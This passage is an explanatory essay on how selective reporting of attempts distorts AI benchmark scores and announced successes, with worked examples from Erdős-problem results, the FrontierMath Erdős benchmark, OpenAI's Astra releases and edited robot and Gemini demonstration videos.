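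Milgrom's buyers can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", but leaderboard readers can't, because the number of tries is hidden. Milgrom suggested studying sellers whose number of results nobody can verify, but didn't explore that case. If readers assume 27 tries for every developer, they will reject a margin of 2.5 from a developer that tested only one model. That developer can't prove it tested only one unless it used a public registry or let the evaluator control the test.

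Scepticism works better when the number of possible results is public. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the seller's data. The seller shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, a reader who knows that a company ran ten comparable benchmarks but sees only its best three results can assume that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of those three.

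In real markets, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research on food labels, where makers of healthier products disclose nutritional facts voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often don't. Mandatory labels improved consumers' welfare by making the bad qualities visible. Public report cards in healthcare had the more harmful side effect of giving providers a reason to choose which patients to treat. Requiring developers to disclose a score can likewise encourage them to influence the sample it is based on.

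A developer's silence about unreported runs is easier to interpret if the developer was asked about them directly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports state whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier model versions without reporting the results, and give any legal or strategic reasons that limited publication. A developer could still answer falsely, but readers would be able to see if it left the answer blank.

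### When a selected score is more informative

A score that a developer selected can tell readers more than one chosen at random, if they know exactly how it was selected. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare the highest values from a large sample with the same number of random values. They prove that selection always helps the person judging the data when the noise is normal and always hurts that person with some other kinds of noise. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who must either ask questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger set.

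Selection can make an estimate more precise because the best of several scores varies less than a single score. Suppose ten models have the same unknown accuracy, near 70%, and independent errors on a 500-question test. One model's score has a standard error of 2.05 points. The highest of the ten scores is 3.2 points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 1.2 points. A reader who knows the score is the best of ten can subtract 3.2 points and get a more precise estimate than a randomly chosen score would give.

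The corrected score's advantage over a single score shrinks when the models' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, its standard error is 1.9 points, barely lower than a single score's. Selection can also make the estimate worse if the noise sometimes produces very large values. For exponential noise, which has a long upper tail, the standard deviation of the highest of ten values is about 24% larger than that of one random value.

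The benefit also depends on knowing the number of tries. Di Tillio and colleagues extended an earlier version of their analysis to selection that the reader is unsure about or doesn't expect. In the example with independent errors, suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the developer tested one model or reported the best of ten. The best fixed correction is halfway between the corrections for those two cases, so it is too large if the developer tested one model and too small if it tested ten.

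| What the reader knows | Points to subtract | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested one model | 0 | 2.05 |
| The score is the best of ten | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| One or ten, equally likely | 1.6 | 2.3 |

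## Reading demonstrations and announced successes

Many AI successes reach the public without a score. A company may post a proof of an old conjecture, or a video of a robot folding laundry, without saying how many attempts the system made. Whether the missing count matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude.

### One success, two possible claims

An *existence claim* is that a system did something at least once. A *rate claim* is that it will succeed a certain share of the time, on a certain kind of task, at a certain cost.

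A valid proof shows that a system can solve a problem, whether it took one attempt or ten thousand, so readers can accept that claim without a record of failures. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats AI's recent mathematical results this way, as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for the same system needs to know how often it succeeds, and judging that requires the number of attempts, their cost and how the company chose the problems.

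The number of attempts can matter even for an existence claim if the check is unreliable. Suppose a system answers 4,000 open problems and gets 80 right. If referees wrongly approve 2% of the other 3,920 answers, they will approve about 78 false proofs, nearly as many as the true ones. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, removes almost all of this risk. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original question and that nobody had answered it before.

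According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, some OpenAI staff promoted GPT-5 results as mathematical breakthroughs in October 2025, and Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, later deleted his post. GPT-5 had found answers to ten problems that a public database listed as open, but other people had already published those answers. The claim that GPT-5 found ten solutions was therefore true only as a description of a literature search.

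### Tao's list

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observes that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability doesn't come from controlled conditions in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Companies announce successes and not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of *human scaffolding* (help from people), and how much of the solution was already in the literature, which Tao calls contamination.

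A single run can contain many attempts. OpenAI's published prompt for one proof of a 50-year-old conjecture instructed the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

Human help can be just as hard to see. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier. Price had a fresh chatbot check a proposed solution, and repeated this until he had one that looked workable. Although the model supplied the mathematics, people chose the problems, found the wording that worked and decided when to stop.

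Barreto and Price also ran into contamination. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted what the two believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom add that researchers rarely test different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which model is best or when models first became able to solve these problems. They describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

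### Three records with a denominator

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of Erdős problems, and several groups have counted how many of them AI can solve. In a January post, Tao (2026) recommended one such record, in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven document failures as well as successes. The success rate on Erdős problems was 1% or 2%. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate gives roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough for regular reports of success. Most successes were on easy problems, so the rate isn't the chance of solving a typical problem.

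Feng, Trinh and colleagues give a much more detailed account in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia has a built-in checker for proofs written in ordinary language, and people graded the answers that passed.

| Stage | Number |
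|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Depending on the rows chosen, Aletheia's success rate is 31.5% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200), 1.9% (13 of 700) or 0.6% (4 of 700). The first rate includes 50 answers that solved a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had a solution in the literature, so 13 of 700 isn't the rate at which Aletheia solves open problems. The rates out of 700 may also miss correct answers, because people didn't grade the 488 problems where the checker passed nothing.

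The count of new solutions fell from a high of nine to four as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. None was dropped because its proof turned out to be wrong. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would merit a research paper by itself.

The team also discloses a small selection that it made itself. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051, and one rejected it over a step that the other four accepted. The team couldn't agree, so it used the answer from another run, which it had done for a different purpose, and included both answers in its published log.

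In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The 353 were statements that volunteers had already translated into formal logic, and one problem can produce several statements. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine covered seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. If every attempt cost $300, each resolved statement cost about $11,800, including the failed attempts.

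### FrontierMath Erdős

The three records depend on whichever problems were available, including many that nobody had worked on for decades. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark made only of problems that mathematicians care about. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August and whose solutions, if found by a person, would each be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

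The system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and works without human help or internet access. A separate program accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the original statement without extra assumptions, so the system can't succeed by changing the statement.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1) resolved none.

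The budget rule lowered the score. In the same run, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had worked on since 1931. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluators metered its spending at roughly half the true rate. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so the evaluators left it out. Without the limit, the score would have been 4%.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and kept these results separate from the score. The table covers the five conjectures that Astra resolved at least once, counting the official attempts, and 56 others on which it completed more than one attempt. Astra resolved none of the remaining seven.

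| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, each tried two to five times | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved two of the conjectures every time and almost none of the others even once, so its 3% score doesn't mean that it has a 3% chance on each one. Counting every conjecture that it solved at least once, as pass@k does, raises the total from two to five. It also raises the cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, or from roughly $10,000 to $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

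The score is a rough guide to how Astra would do on similar problems. With two successes in 68, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10% even if the 68 were a random sample. But Bloom chose them himself, and he could choose only problems that earlier AI attempts had failed to solve. He couldn't include the unit distance conjecture, for example, because an OpenAI model had disproved it in May. The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

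### Why a 3% score and major proofs fit together

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from the more than 700 AI-written papers that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The release also included some of the year's most important mathematics. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Another settled Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions.

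The 25% figure (17 out of 68) is compatible with Astra's 3% because it counts solutions by anyone, with any system, after any number of attempts and at any cost. OpenAI's release also used an internal model that Epoch AI had not scored. Epoch AI lists solutions from its official runs, its own extra attempts and outside groups separately, and only the official runs count towards a model's score.

A single model could also produce both kinds of result. Suppose it has a 3% chance of solving each problem. If its developer runs it on 4,000 problems, it will solve about 120, and the developer can announce the three most famous. On a fixed list of 68, it will solve about two. Even with a success rate of one in a thousand, it would have a 98% chance of solving at least one of the 4,000.

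In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra without saying how many problems it had tried. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten, so the existence claims were well supported. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledging that the company had tried other major problems without success. *OpenAI, updated* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog Persiflage, passes on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in total, but cautions that the source might not be an insider.

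If the rumour that OpenAI tried 500 problems is right, its ten published theorems represent a success rate of 2%. Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten, and noted that the company did not say how many attempts at that price failed. At $2,000 for each of 500 problems, the total would be $1 million, or $100,000 per published theorem. The theorems would still be true, but a university planning to buy the same service would need fifty times the budget that the $2,000 figure suggests.

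After a system succeeds at a task, its developer can run it again to measure how often it succeeds. OpenAI did this for the unit distance conjecture, testing how often its models solved it with different amounts of computing. The new runs give a fair estimate of the success rate on that problem, but they don't show how the models would do on the other Erdős problems OpenAI had tried, because OpenAI picked this one after a model had solved it.

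### Robots and product videos

A video of a robot is harder to interpret than a proof because viewers can't check it themselves. Suppose a company posts an uncut video in which its robot folds ten shirts in a row. A robot with a one-in-five chance of spoiling each shirt will fold ten in a row about 11% of the time. If the company films 20 takes, it has about a 90% chance of getting at least one perfect video. The uncut video rules out splicing, but it doesn't show how many takes the company discarded.

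Companies also edit their demonstrations. In a December 2023 video, Google's Gemini model seemed to chat with someone about drawings as he made them. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and later confirmed that it had prompted the model with still images and text. The video showed that Gemini could interpret the pictures, but not that it could hold such a conversation at that speed.

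With robots, viewers also need to know who is in control. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for a household robot called NEO in October 2025. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset operated it remotely. That was a fair demonstration of the robot's body and hands, and 1X was open about the operator. But a short clip of NEO loading a dishwasher could easily have led viewers to think it was working by itself.

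### Questions for one announcement

OpenAI's October 2026 release disclosed more than most announcements. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised figures on how many problems it had attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports about 4,000 attempted problems, with the papers grouped into 372 results. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

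| Question | Answer for the October release |
|---|---|
| What succeeded, and who checked it? | 372 results, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. |
| How many problems did the system try? | About 4,000 |
| How did the company choose them? | The announcement doesn't explain. |
| How many attempts did each problem get? | Most successes came from one prompt, but the announcement doesn't give the number of runs per problem. |
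| What did it cost, including failures? | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. This average doesn't include the failures. |
| What help did people give? | OpenAI published the prompts for ten results. |
| Can a user get the same system? | Not at the time, because the model was internal. |

The 372 results are 9.3% of the 4,000 problems tried. OpenAI counted only 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Full solutions make up about 5.9% of the 4,000 problems, and results with a complete Lean proof about 3.9%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two rates may come from problems of very different difficulty, so the drop isn't evidence that the model got worse.

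Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for an average result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed problems used as much computing as successful ones, the true cost per result was nearly eleven times higher. The zeta-function proof is an exception, because OpenAI said it didn't come from the standard procedure.

That proof is also the release's best-supported existence claim. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can quickly confirm that it expresses the intended theorem. A mathematician can build on the theorem without knowing how many attempts it took, but has little reason to expect a 9% success rate on their own problems. They could get a better estimate by listing 50 of those problems before trying the released model, running it once on each, and counting every failure.
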